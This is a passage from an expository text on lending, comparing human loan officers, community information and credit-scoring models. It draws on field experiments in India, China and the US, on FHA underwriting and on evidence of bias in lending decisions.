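Traders in West Bengal earned money from good choices, but ordinary neighbours have no such reason to be accurate. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) tested what neighbours know and when they report it honestly. They studied owners of very small manufacturing, retail and service businesses, rather than farmers, around the city of Amravati in Maharashtra. J-PAL's *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs* describes the design. Each of the 1,345 households had a business with at most $1,000 of capital and no permanent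 paid staff. In groups of about five neighbours, people ranked one another by how much they thought a $100 grant would raise each person's profits. A third of them then won the grant in a lottery.

Neighbours were good at predicting which owners would earn high returns from a grant. The average grant returned 9.4% a month, while grants to owners in the top third of the neighbours' rankings returned 24% to 30%. In an earlier version of the paper, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020) could not rule out a return of zero for the middle and bottom thirds. The rankings also added information beyond what a form could have collected. According to J-PAL, the top third of owners by traits such as age, education and household size earned 13.6% a month, while the top third by those traits and the rankings together earned 38%. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the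 main findings and found one minor coding error, which did not change the conclusions.

These were grants, so the study shows that neighbours can predict who will prosper, but a lender needs to know who will repay. An owner who will either triple her stock or lose all of it may have the highest expected return in the street and still be a bad credit risk. The lender collects the same interest however well she does, and bears part of the loss if she fails.

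The researchers also told some groups that the person whom members ranked highest would receive extra lottery tickets. People in those groups favoured friends and family, and the accuracy of their rankings fell by 30% to 34%. Letting members see one another's answers doubled accuracy when the rankings had no consequences, but did little when a grant depended on them. Paying for accurate answers improved accuracy in both cases, and more than doubled it when a grant was at stake. Someone who answered honestly could expect to earn about 100 rupees extra, or two-thirds of an average day's wage. The researchers estimate that collecting rankings this way would add 40 rupees, or $0.70, to the cost of a loan.

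In Thailand's village funds, local people controlled much larger sums. From 2001, the government gave every village one million baht, about $24,000, for an elected committee of residents to lend out. Diego Vera-Cossio explains in an article for the Inter-American Development Bank that committees had to weigh need, credit history and the promise of a borrower's project, all of which are partly subjective. In *Targeting Credit Through Community Members*, Vera-Cossio (2022) found that the committees lent to villagers who were richer, less productive and better connected to the local elite, which threatened the programme's survival. Informal lending between households partly corrected the allocation, because connected borrowers passed credit on to unconnected ones.

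The Thai committees may have known who the productive villagers were, but their members could defend almost any choice by citing one criterion or another. An agent in West Bengal, by contrast, lost money if his borrowers failed to repay. The programmes differed in many other ways, so this comparison cannot prove that incentives explain the different results. The Maharashtra experiment is better evidence because it assigned the stakes at random.

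An American farm lender that counts reputation as part of character should expect similar distortions. Dan's neighbour may rent land to him and want him to get the loan, or may hope to buy his fields if he fails. The lender can ask several people, prefer those with nothing to gain, and compare their reports with how the loans turned out. It should also distinguish a report that Dan plants late, which others can check, from a report that he is "not one of us".

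### What satellites and sales records can supply

Lenders can now get part of what Ruth's neighbour knows from data. Weather records can place a hailstorm over a particular farm, and satellite images can show what happened to the crop. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, so analysts commonly measure the state of a crop with an index:

(N − R) / (N + R)

N and R are the shares of near-infrared and red light that the field reflects. A healthy field that reflects 50% of the near-infrared and 5% of the red scores 0.82. If damage changes those shares to 30% and 15%, the score falls to 0.33.

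A lender could compare each field with nearby fields of the same crop over several seasons. Because those fields share the same weather, a persistent gap suggests a difference in management or soil, while a sudden drop after one storm suggests bad luck. With these data, a model could detect the hail damage, add $30,000 back to Ruth's result and distinguish her from Dan without a farm visit. Sales records could also help. A dairy's records show how much milk a farmer delivers each month and how it scores on quality tests, which reveals more about her management than an annual tax return does.

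Some of the West Bengal evidence favours this approach more than it first appears to. In the 2020 draft, the researchers estimated farmers' productivity from the scale of each household's potato growing over three years, and satellite images that identified potato fields could record much of that. Household characteristics such as landholding explained only 16% of the differences in productivity, or 23% with a statistical method that picks out the most useful predictors. The researchers took this as evidence that local agents know things an outsider cannot observe, but the low percentages reflect the limits of household surveys more than those of data in general.

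In the same experiment, farmers under both schemes expanded their planting and harvests by similar amounts, but only the traders' borrowers earned more, partly because their costs per unit fell. A lender using images to judge these farmers by the greenness or area of their crops would have rated the two groups about the same. To tell them apart, the lender would have needed to know what they paid for seed, fertiliser and pesticide, which the traders were in a good position to know.

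Small fields also limit the use of satellite data. Figures in the draft imply that recommended households without a programme loan planted about a third of an acre of potatoes. In a satellite image with pixels ten metres across, that is about 13 pixels, several of which would include part of a neighbouring field. A 500-acre corn farm covers more than 20,000. Satellite data therefore work best for large farms, whose loans are often big enough to pay for an officer's visit, and worst for smallholders whose loans are too small to cover one.

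Better algorithms won't necessarily make up for weak data. Writing about support for small firms in Ghana, Awadey, Boudreau and Davies (2026) say that attempts to predict entrepreneurs' success from the information such programmes collect have been disappointing, even with modern machine learning. Their point concerns application data and may not apply to years of crop images and sales records.

A fair test of local knowledge would give a model the crop, weather and sales data first and then check whether adding an officer's or neighbour's opinion improved its predictions of repayment. Neither Indian experiment did this. The Maharashtra researchers compared neighbours' rankings with traits such as age and schooling, and the West Bengal researchers compared one kind of local agent with another.

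Even a model that passed this test would lack some relevant data when a farm changed. If Ruth switches from corn to vegetables, ten years of images will show a crop she no longer grows, and if she hands the farm to her son, they will show the results of her work rather than his. A farm visit is warranted for loans that follow such a change, and for loans after a bad year when the data cannot explain the loss.

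## First-time borrowers and people with little credit history

A 23-year-old care worker who rents a flat and has never borrowed has much less to show a loan officer than a farmer, whose fields the officer can visit even after a bad harvest. Her credit file is thin and nobody at the bank has dealt with her before, so anyone who reviews her application will have only documents to go on. The case for relationship lending therefore does not fully apply to her. The alternative to human review is to give the model more data about her, such as the payments into and out of her bank account.

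### How a model treats a missing record

If 20% of past borrowers with three missed payments later defaulted, a lender has some reason to expect a similar risk from the next applicant with that record. For an applicant with no record, the lender has only the average default rate for people without records, a group that may include both very good and very bad risks. If that rate is above the lender's cut-off, a model that can't tell these applicants apart refuses them all, as it would the small firms that only a loan officer could divide into safer and riskier halves.

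Many scoring systems return no score, and the lender then refuses or refers the application according to its own rule. Other models fill each blank with a default value, and the choice of value can change the result. Entering zero for missed payments makes the care worker look like a careful borrower, while entering zero for years of credit history makes her look like a risky beginner. A decision-tree model can instead send every applicant with a particular blank down the same branch, chosen because it best fitted past cases.

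A model can also produce an estimate with a wide margin of error. If a bank has lent to n similar people and a share p of them defaulted, the standard error of the estimate is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If 4 of 50 past borrowers defaulted, the estimated default rate is 8%, with a 95% range from roughly 0.5% to 15.5%. With 5,000 past borrowers and the same default rate, the range narrows to about 7.2% to 8.8%. The extra cases make the group estimate more precise, but the lender still needs new facts about a particular applicant to judge whether she is a good or bad risk.

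### How many Americans have no score

A 2015 report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, estimated that 11.0% of American adults, or 25.9 million people, had no credit record in December 2010. This was the standard figure for ten years. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) reduced it to 5.8%, or 13.5 million, because the original data had left out records that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. The new estimate also stopped counting a lender's enquiry as a credit record, which partly offset the reduction.

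The revision mostly reclassified people from having no credit record to having a record without a score, so the estimated share of adults without a score in 2010 changed only from 19.3% to 18.4%. By December 2020, the latest date in the CFPB's estimates, the share had fallen to 12.5%, or about 32 million people. Of all adults, 2.7% (7.0 million) had no record, 3.9% had a record with too little information to score, and 5.9% had a record with no recently reported activity.

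Nearly half of the people without a score had an old credit record and were not first-time borrowers. Some of the others may have had only a debt in collection, so a person without a score can have a bad credit history rather than none. The count also depends on the scoring model, and Kambara notes that other models might score some of these people.

### A person who reads the documents

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures American mortgage lenders against losses, has software called the TOTAL scorecard that rates applications "Accept" or "Refer". A "Refer" sends the application to manual underwriting, which follows a detailed FHA procedure. A 2014 letter from HUD, the FHA's parent department, applies the same procedure to borrowers who have no credit score and did not go through the scorecard, and to some who received an "Accept". Union Home Mortgage's *FHA Manual Underwriting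 Quick Summary* (2025), a guide for the lender's staff, still lists a "Refer" among the common reasons for manual underwriting.

HUD's *Final Underwriting Decision (Manual)* (2016) sets a fixed order for manual underwriting. The underwriter assesses the borrower's credit and debts, then income, then assets, and verifies the insurance premium and the loan amount. The underwriter then considers two ratios and any compensating factors before deciding whether to approve the loan, a decision for which the underwriter is "ultimately responsible". HUD's *Credit Requirements (Manual)* (2015) requires the lender to use the same credit report and scores that it sent to the scorecard, so any new information has to come from other documents. According to Gustan Cho Associates' *FHA Manual Underwriting Mortgage Guidelines*, a mortgage broker's guide, the lender must document the borrower's housing-payment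 history and savings as well as income, debts and credit history. Years of paying rent can therefore count in favour of an applicant who has never borrowed.

The ratios compare the borrower's monthly obligations with monthly income. Gustan Cho Associates' *Manual Underwriting DTI Guidelines* gives the 2025 limits as 31% for housing costs and 43% for all debt payments, rising to 37% and 47% with one compensating factor. Suppose an applicant earns $5,000 a month, pays $300 a month on other debts, and wants a mortgage that costs $1,700 a month. Her total ratio of 40% is acceptable, but her housing ratio of 34% is too high unless she has a compensating factor. If she already pays $1,650 in rent, the small increase may count as one. The Lenders Network's *FHA Compensating Factors*, a commercial guide, also lists cash reserves, income left over after regular expenses, and long, stable employment.

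The procedure also requires savings, which for homes with one or two units must equal at least one monthly mortgage payment. When it finalised the rules, HUD made a change for borrowers who exceed the 31% housing limit but have little or no discretionary debt and so stay within 43% overall. Many people who have borrowed little fit this description. But HUD also ties the maximum ratios to the borrower's credit score, so someone with no score may not be allowed the higher ratios that other applicants get with a compensating factor.

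These rules leave underwriters much less discretion than the loan officer in Stein's theory has, although Gustan Cho Associates describe underwriters as having a great deal. Underwriters mostly collect hard information that the credit bureaus lack and check it against limits. This can still get a good applicant approved, since a rent history is useful evidence even if the underwriter has no special insight. Lenders may also add stricter requirements of their own, so they can refuse a referred borrower who meets the FHA's standards.

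The procedure's existence is weak evidence that underwriters judge these borrowers well. FHA insurance makes lenders more willing to approve doubtful loans, as SBA guarantees do for small firms. A fair test would compare defaults on manually underwritten loans with a model's predictions from the same documents. The procedure is at least affordable for a mortgage, because an extra hour or two of reading adds little to the cost of originating the loan. WTOP, a Washington news station, cites Freddie Mac data from 2023 that put that cost at about $11,600, about two-thirds of it for labour.

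### What bank-account data add

A bank account can show wages, savings, rent and overdrafts, even for people who have never borrowed. Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, tested such "cash-flow" data for FinRegLab, a US non-profit research centre. They combined anonymised credit bureau and bank-account records and built several models, some using logistic regression and others using XGBoost, a common machine-learning method based on decision trees. They then compared the predictions with what happened to accounts opened in 2018 and 2019.

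The study measures accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Logistic regression on credit bureau data scored 0.8653, so it ranked about 865 of every 1,000 such pairs correctly. Adding bank-account data raised this by about 3 pairs, switching to machine learning without the bank data by about 18, and doing both by about 20.

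Zhao and Cochran then simulated a cautious lender that approves applicants with an estimated default risk of up to 3%. The table shows the share of applicants approved.

| Applicants | Regression, credit data | Regression, credit and bank data | Machine learning, credit data | Machine learning, credit and bank data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65.2% | 65.7% | 67.7% | 68.2% |
| Recent negative items on record | 8.5% | 9.6% | 13.1% | 15.0% |
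| No negative items on record | 90.8% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| Low or moderate income | 40.3% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 42.0% |
| Middle or upper income | 69.9% | 70.8% | 72.3% | 73.1% |

Bank data helped applicants with recent negative items more than those with clean records, perhaps because a healthy account can show recovery from an earlier problem. But the data lowered approvals for people on low or moderate incomes, so a lender that adds it to help poorer applicants may end up approving fewer of them. With machine learning, the model also approved a smaller share of this group's eventual defaulters, down from 5.9% to 5.4%. Even if one in five applicants in the group defaulted, defaulters would make up only about an eighth of the net reduction in approvals, and the rest would be people who repaid. Any strict cut-off has this effect, because most people with a 5% risk of default repay.

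The study provides little evidence about borrowers like the care worker, because its sample included few people with little credit history and leaned towards higher incomes and good credit scores. Zhao and Cochran believe that bank data would have helped more in a sample with more such people, but acknowledge that they cannot show this. Their data also cover only people who obtained credit, and the applicants without credit records whom lenders approved may be safer borrowers than those they refused. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, two large lenders, supported the study, but it found only modest benefits from bank data and does not seem promotional.

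For people with no credit history, the researchers suggest models that use only bank data. They estimate that these models could score 18 to 40 million American adults, out of an estimated 50 million without scores. That total relies on the CFPB's original 2010 shares. On the corrected 2020 figures, the range would be closer to 16 to 26 million. The lower figure assumes that all of the 6.4% of adults without a bank account also lack a credit score, and the higher one assumes that 80% of people without scores have a usable account.

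New firms may benefit more from lenders' use of bank data. FinRegLab's *Sharpening the Focus* (2025) covers more than 38,000 loans from two online lenders and examines recent bank statements as a supplement to business owners' personal credit scores. In its announcement of the study, FinRegLab (2025) says the bank data improved predictions especially for early-stage and financially constrained companies. Because the data supplemented owners' scores, the result supports lending to a new bakery whose owner has a credit history more than lending to one whose owner has none.

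Software companies make larger claims. In a 2024 press release quoted by WTOP, the vendor Zest AI said it had helped lenders approve 49% more Latino applicants and 41% more Black applicants without taking more risk. The figures come from the vendor, which groups applicants by ethnicity, sex and age rather than by length of credit history.

In January 2026, Fannie Mae added machine-learning models to Desktop Underwriter, the main American system for automated mortgage underwriting, expecting them to assess applicants' risk better, according to WTOP. Zhao and Cochran's results make an improvement plausible, since changing the method helped much more than adding bank data did. But a better method gets more out of the records an applicant already has, so the change may do little for people who have none.

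### What strangers can tell about a borrower

Neither FHA underwriting nor bank data makes much use of soft information. Prosper.com, an early online loan market, offers a test of whether strangers can use it. People asked for unsecured three-year loans of up to $25,000 and could post photographs and explain why they needed the money. Individual lenders offered as little as $50 each and named the lowest interest rate they would accept. *Screening Peers Softly* (Iyer, Khwaja and colleagues, 2016) covers 17,212 of these loans from February 2007 to October 2008.

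The lenders saw a borrower's income, debts and past missed payments, but only a broad credit category, which usually covered 40 points of the score. The researchers, who had the exact score, treated the interest rate set by the bidding as the lenders' joint estimate of risk and compared how well the rate and the score predicted default. The rate had an AUC of 0.682 and the score had 0.625. Chance gives an AUC of 0.5, so the rate's improvement over chance was 45% larger than the score's.

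This is impressive for amateurs who never met the borrowers, but a bank can do better than a credit score. Iyer and colleagues also built a statistical model from all the standard financial information, including the exact score and recent employment, and it reached 0.710. That figure flatters the model because the researchers fitted it to the same loans it was predicting. When they fitted it to earlier loans and tested it on later ones, the lenders' improvement over chance was 93% of the model's. The lenders therefore predicted more accurately than the credit score but less accurately than a model designed for the same market.

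Soft information, such as photographs and written explanations, counted for relatively more among borrowers with scores below 680, mainly because standard financial facts were less informative for this group. The researchers estimated how much each kind of information added once lenders had the rest. Financial facts had an AUC of 0.573 for these borrowers and 0.592 for those with higher scores, while photographs and written explanations had almost the same AUC in both groups, at 0.538 and 0.535. When the researchers looked at the share of the loan repaid rather than whether the borrower defaulted, some soft information was also less useful for borrowers with low scores. Overall, lenders predicted default much less accurately for borrowers with low scores than for those with high scores.

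The most useful non-standard fact was the highest interest rate the borrower was willing to pay. A safer borrower can hold out for a low rate because she has other places to borrow, while a riskier one needs her request to succeed. Adding this rate to the model raised its AUC from 0.7103 to 0.7135, and adding the other non-standard facts that the researchers could code raised it only to 0.7140. A lender could collect the rate on a form without asking anyone to judge the borrower's character.

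Every borrower in the study had a credit score, so the results apply to the care worker only by analogy. A typical loan also had about 60 lenders, who were risking their own money and whose individual errors could partly cancel out. A single salaried underwriter reading her explanation would not be risking their own money, and there would be no other lenders to offset the underwriter's errors. Attaching her photograph could also introduce bias.

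### India's rule on first-time borrowers

*First-time borrowers not bound by CIBIL score for loans* (Millennium Post, August 2025) reported a parliamentary answer by Pankaj Chaudhary, a junior finance minister in India. He said that India's central bank had set no minimum credit score and had advised lenders not to refuse people solely because they had no credit history. The CIBIL score comes from one of India's credit bureaus.

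In draft directions for banks, the Reserve Bank of India advises lenders not to reject first-time borrowers "just because they have no credit history". The advice does not mention a human reviewer. The Reserve Bank first gave it in a separate direction in January 2025, as part of a list of best practices that lenders must take into account when they write or review their board-approved policies.

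An Indian bank can therefore comply by using software that scores bank-account data, and it can still refuse a first-time borrower because her income is too low or she can't prove it. It would not comply if its system automatically refused everyone without a credit score. Some Indian banks appear to use other data for new borrowers, according to *Banks turn to alternate data sources than credit score*, an article from the trade association BIIA. A source in the article says the bureau score carries only 15% of the weight in home loans and 20% in vehicle and personal loans. The government plans a separate Grameen Credit Score for rural borrowers, according to Outlook Money's *Government explains CIBIL cannot be compulsory parameter for small loans*.

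### Matching the remedy to the borrower

Better data seem the right remedy for the care worker if she wants a small loan and her wages and rent go through a bank account. At the margins in the bakery example, the bank would earn $45 on a $1,000 loan, which is less than an hour of an underwriter's time costs. An underwriter who didn't know her would learn most of what matters from the same transactions a model can use, although there is still little direct evidence on how accurately models estimate risk for people with no credit history at all.

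A person is more useful when there is good evidence that automated data sources don't include. An applicant may have paid her landlord in cash and kept the receipts, or may have repaid loans for ten years in another country. Somebody has to ask for the records, check that they are genuine and decide what they show. The loan must be large enough to justify the cost of this work, so manual review is better suited to mortgages. A person can also help when bank data are misleading. If a couple keep their savings in the husband's account, a model that uses only the wife's account data may make her look poor, but an underwriter can ask about other savings. Lenders that adopt bank data should probably have a person review some of the resulting refusals, particularly those of poorer applicants, whose approvals fell in Zhao and Cochran's simulation.

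Some people have neither an active account nor any documents, and interviewing a stranger is a poor substitute for those records. A lender can learn about them by making a small loan and offering a larger one after they repay, as the microfinance lender in West Bengal did, starting with loans of about $40. Software can run such a scheme if the lender accepts that some of the first loans won't be repaid.

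## The case for letting the model decide

Software may be the only affordable way to review a $40 loan. Supporters of automated lending also argue that human review makes decisions worse on many larger loans, even when the lender can easily afford it. People judge similar applicants differently, struggle to weigh dozens of facts together, and are influenced by commissions and sometimes by prejudice. Their time also costs money. If these drawbacks cost more than a loan officer's extra knowledge is worth, the lender should let the model decide.

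### A randomised experiment with car loans

The best evidence comes from a large American buyer of subprime car loans, which go to people with poor credit records. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) uses an experiment in which the lender, starting in 2013, randomly assigned each application to an automated system or one of its underwriters. Jansen and colleagues report in conference slides from 2021 that the experiment covered about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships and led to some 140,000 loans.

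Underwriters have little soft information about car loans arranged through dealers, because they never meet the customer. The customer agrees a price with the dealer, who sends her application to several lenders. Those that want the loan bid for it, and the dealer picks the bid that pays him best among those she will accept. The underwriter has to decide whom to lend to and what to charge, mostly from a form. The dealer sometimes passes on something extra about the customer, but his account may be biased because he wants to sell the car.

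Jansen and colleagues explain in their online appendix that the "machine" was just an equation. It combined facts such as credit score and income, using weights from a regression that estimated the risk of default. The underwriters considered similar facts but used written guidelines to place each borrower in a risk tier, then charged that tier's interest rate.

The researchers measured profit as the present value of what the lender received, minus what it paid for the loan, as a percentage of what it paid. Loans that people underwrote earned 26.4%. Loans that the machine underwrote earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative gain of 10.2%, and were 1.6 points less likely to default, a relative reduction of 6.8%. Only about 13% of the loans had reached the end of their original term, so the researchers had to project many of the remaining payments. But the profit gap was almost as large,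 at 2.5 points, among loans that had reached the end of their term.

Borrowers paid for some of this gain, because the machine's loans carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher. *Human vs. Machine* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020), a preliminary draft of the study, puts the average loan at about $17,800 over 69 months. The higher rate adds roughly $4.40 a month to such a loan, or $300 in all. That is only 1.7% of the loan even if every borrower pays in full, so higher interest probably explains only part of the profit gap.

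The table shows the machine's profit advantage in percentage points, with borrowers divided into thirds by credit score and by debt relative to income.

| | High credit score | Medium credit score | Low credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 2.64 | 1.77 | 2.39 |
| Medium debt | 2.45 | 2.92 | 3.98 |
| High debt | 2.44 | 3.52 | 5.31 |

In the published abstract, Jansen and colleagues describe the model and the underwriters as performing similarly on simple, low-risk loans. This understates the underwriters' shortfall. The gap for the safest borrowers is half the gap for the riskiest, but at 2.64 points it is still sizeable.

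The researchers also graded loans by complexity, measured as the likely size of a statistical model's error in predicting default. The machine's advantage over these underwriters grew with complexity, which is awkward for lenders that let software handle the easy applications and refer the hard ones to staff.

### Commissions, cut-offs and inconsistency

Part of the underwriters' trouble came from how the lender paid them. In conference comments on *Rise of the Machines*, Indarte (2021) says they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly amount that depended on how their loans performed. An underwriter who won a bad loan collected the per-contract pay immediately, while the losses appeared over the following years.

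The lender required an exception and a higher rate for high-risk loans of more than 125% of the car's value, so the limit on a $14,000 car was $17,500. An underwriter who wants to win the bid has a reason to lend to a risky borrower just below the limit, where he can offer a competitive rate without breaking the rules. Loans that people underwrote clustered there, and on those loans the machine's profit advantage rose to 7.5 points. Its advantage in defaults over three years was 8 points larger than on other loans close to the limit.

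The lender could also try to fix this agency problem by paying underwriters differently or replacing the sharp limit with prices that rise gradually. Indarte also asks whether complex loans are simply easier to manipulate. If so, the growing gap may reflect commissions more than people's ability to analyse difficult cases. The experiment can't fully separate these two effects, so its results might not hold for salaried staff.

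Human underwriters were also slightly less consistent. Jansen and colleagues predicted each loan's interest rate from its characteristics, then measured how far the actual rate departed from the prediction. The departures were about 0.06 standard deviations larger when a person set the rate. Some of these departures could have reflected useful knowledge about the borrower, but there is no sign in the profit figures that such knowledge outweighed the underwriters' other mistakes.

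Workload and timing can affect how well officers use soft information. *Making sense of soft information* (2018), a study of a credit union's internal reports, found that using soft information led to worse loans when officers were busy, before weekends, around national holidays, and when officers had a background in sales. A credit model's score does not depend on how busy the staff are or when the application is assessed.

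### Loan officers who could telephone the borrower

Officers who can question applicants should be harder for a model to beat. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2022) studies such officers at a Chinese lender to small businesses. The 2020 version covers more than 30,000 unsecured loans from 2011 to 2015, averaging about 55,000 yuan ($8,000).

Field staff visited each business, collected its accounts and took photographs. The lender's system then assigned the application at random to an officer at headquarters, who saw up to 70 recorded facts. The officer could telephone the borrower, relatives or colleagues, and did so for about half the applications. All borrowers paid 24% to 25% interest, so after approving an application, the officer mainly had to decide how much to lend.

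Liu trained a machine-learning model on some of the loans to predict repayment, and tested it on the rest. To keep the comparison realistic, Liu did not let the model lend more than the officers had lent. For example, if the officers had granted loans of 30,000, 50,000 and 80,000 yuan in one month, the simulation gave the 80,000 to the borrower the model rated safest and the 30,000 to the one it rated riskiest. No borrower could receive more than she had asked for.

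The officers earned a 15.6% profit on the money they lent, and the simulated reallocation earned 21.5%. The officers' figure reflects whatever they had learned by telephone. Having more data does not fully explain the model's lead. When Liu trained it only on earlier months, it overtook the officers by the sixth month, and it still did better when trained on one officer's past loans at a time.

But a plain linear regression earned only 13.5%, less than the officers did. A regression equation had beaten the staff at the American car lender, so how well simple models perform seems to depend on the setting. American credit files may suit a simple formula better, or underwriters on commission may be easier to beat. Either way, a lender should test its own model against its own staff before removing them.

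The officers erred by using too few facts and by treating each fact separately. Liu had 205 variables after splitting categories such as industry into separate ones. The model's predictions used 147 of them, while individual officers' decisions used between 25 and 56. Weighted sums of those few variables explained 83% to 92% of the variation in officers' decisions. A similar sum of the 147 explained only 66% of the variation in the model's predictions, because the model also used combinations of variables.

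Officers also overreacted to alarming figures. Liu flagged borrowers who were in the worst 5% on at least one accounting measure. Of those who defaulted, 28.1% were flagged, compared with 15.8% of those who did not, so the flag is a real but modest warning. At a hypothetical overall default rate of 20%, a flagged borrower would have a 31% risk of default, and about seven in ten would still repay. Officers tended to lend these borrowers too little. Experience did not reduce this tendency and may have increased it.

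### What the officers learned that the data lacked

Liu also found that the officers knew things the records did not contain. To measure this, Liu built a second model for each officer, which predicted the officer's decisions instead of the borrower's repayment. The difference between the two is an estimate of soft information:

s = L − H(x)

Here L is the amount the officer lent, and H(x) is the amount the officer would usually lend given the recorded facts x. If an officer would usually lend 50,000 yuan but lends 65,000, s is 15,000. The extra might reflect a reassuring telephone call or a good mood. Mood alone would not predict repayment, but s did. Profit was about 1.5 percentage points higher in the top quarter of s than in the bottom quarter.

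Alarming figures improved this part of the officers' work. They spent 13% more time on borrowers who had them, and s varied more and predicted repayment better for those borrowers. Liu explains this with a short model. An officer sees a figure x, such as a change in sales, measured from the average. It may be a reliable sign of the borrower's quality or mostly noise, and w is the weight the officer should put on it. A call that settles how reliable the figure is has a value of:

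x² × Var(w)

Suppose w is equally likely to be 1 or 0.25, so its variance is about 0.14. The call is then worth 0.035 when x is 0.5 and 0.56 when x is 2, which is sixteen times as much. A big drop in sales is therefore worth a call, even though officers tend to read too much into the drop.

These findings would support using people to gather information and a model to weigh it. In an appendix, Liu trained a model on the decisions of the officers who were best at acquiring soft information, and it did better than either the officers or the original model. Unlike the car-loan results, though, all the gains from the model are simulated, using an estimate of how borrowers would have responded to different loan sizes. They also cover only the applicants the lender approved, fewer than half of the total, so the model was dividing money among people the officers had already screened.

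### What manual underwriting costs

The profit figures in the car-loan experiment leave out underwriters' pay, so the saving on staff comes on top of the 2.7 points. On a $17,800 loan, 2.7% is about $480, nearly 12 times the average commission of $41. Salaries and supervision would add to the staff cost, but this lender appears to have lost more money through its underwriters' decisions than it spent on employing them.

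Most of the applications read also did not lead to a loan, since the lender received about 14 for every loan it made. If each took ten minutes to read (an invented figure), an underwriter would spend about 2 hours 20 minutes on applications for each completed loan. A lender that bids for loans in this way has much more to gain from automation than a bank whose applicants usually accept its offer.

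Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, studied the earlier introduction of credit scoring at another large car finance company and estimated a gain of roughly $1,000 a loan. About half the gain came from screening out high-risk borrowers and half from offering more generous loans to safer borrowers, who therefore benefited too.

Letting the model decide saves less time than one might expect. In the 2020 draft of the car-loan study, automation shortened the time between the sale and the lender's payment to the dealer by about half a day out of roughly twelve. Much of the remaining time presumably went on checking documents, which was necessary whether or not the decision was automated. The Chinese lender took one or two weeks to decide, but Liu's model would still have needed the accounts that field staff collected on their visits.

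In *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom*, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2024) found that automated mortgage underwriting cut processing time and raised house prices. Lenders that adopted Freddie Mac's system increased the share of their loans that were large relative to income by around 30%. They attribute an early housing boom in the affected areas to the system's new statistical rules rather than to automation itself. A change to a widely used model can move a local housing market, a much larger effect than one poor underwriter has on a few hundred loans.

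### Unequal treatment by people

Many supporters of automation also expect it to reduce discrimination. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, using the Paycheck Protection Program, the US government's $806 billion scheme to support small firms during the COVID-19 pandemic. Private lenders chose which firms to serve, but the government guaranteed the loans, so a lender could not easily cite default risk to justify turning away a Black-owned firm.

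Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in places with more racial hostility. They were least likely to get them from small and medium-sized banks, which rely most on personal contact. Traditional banks lent more to Black-owned firms under the scheme after automating their processing. Howell and colleagues could not fully explain the pattern by differences in how firms applied, their existing bank relationships, their performance or rates of fraud.

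According to the study, automation helped by making small loans cheaper to process, letting banks reach more places, and removing biased people from the decision. Only the last reason is about prejudice. The software also didn't have to assess credit risk, so the study is good evidence for taking people out of routine processing but little evidence of whether a model that predicts default would treat Black-owned firms fairly.

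On ordinary loans, a difference in approval rates does not prove prejudice, because the groups may differ in risk. Economists look instead at the borrowers whom a lender only just approved. If an examiner accepts locals with a default risk of up to 12% but immigrants only up to 8%, the immigrants who barely qualify will be more profitable than the locals who barely qualify. Assigning applications to examiners at random helps to identify these borrowers, because a lenient examiner approves them and a strict one refuses them. Liu mentions that a British short-term lender studied by Dobbie and co-authors also randomised its applications. Even with this method, Liu could not tell whether any bias against women at the Chinese lender would come from dislike or from an exaggerated stereotype.

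Haste can also produce unequal treatment. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion*, studied loan officers at a major Chinese bank. When officers had less attention to spare, they were more likely to reject applicants of low social and economic status without careful review. A bank could give officers fewer files, but that would raise the cost of each decision.

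Recent evidence on American mortgages suggests a smaller role for prejudice. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) used confidential application data that included the recommendations of automated underwriting systems. They found that differences in credit scores, debts and other recorded risks explained most of the racial gaps in refusals, and that risks missing from their data accounted for at least part of the remaining 1 to 2 percentage points. In the 2024 working-paper version, they conclude that differential treatment has mattered less in recent years than earlier research suggested. If so, removing people from mortgage decisions would narrow these gaps only a little.

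### How a model can carry bias forward

The mortgage study also shows why automation does not guarantee equal outcomes. The underwriting systems did not use race, but they approved minority applicants less often because those applicants tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to what they owned. If past discrimination in jobs or housing left a family with less wealth, an accurate model and an unprejudiced underwriter using the same facts will both pass on some of the effects of that discrimination.

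A model can also learn from a lender's past prejudice, depending on what the lender trains it to predict. Liu's models of individual officers copied their decisions, mistakes included, and a lender that used such a model to approve loans would automate its officers' prejudices. A model that predicts repayment avoids this, but past prejudice can still distort the repayment records it learns from. If a lender used to charge one neighbourhood higher rates, some borrowers there may have defaulted because of those rates, and the model would then rate the whole neighbourhood as risky. The model can also underestimate risk. If officers approved only the best applicants from a minority, that group's repayment record will look unusually good.

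Automation can hurt poorer applicants even if nobody intends it. *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores and Judgmental Review* used loan data from a bank with its own scoring model. Applied strictly, the model refused more low- and moderate-income applicants than either a simple judgement-based system or standard credit bureau scores would have. Indarte cites research by Fuster and co-authors as evidence that algorithmic lending can also widen racial disparities.

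This reply strongly counters the claim that models are neutral, but it gives only limited support for having humans decide. An officer who reads the same credit scores will reproduce much of the same gap and may add a bias of their own. A lender can also run thousands of past applications through a model to see whom it refuses and how a different rule would change the results, but cannot test an officer's judgement this way.

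### Loans these studies leave out

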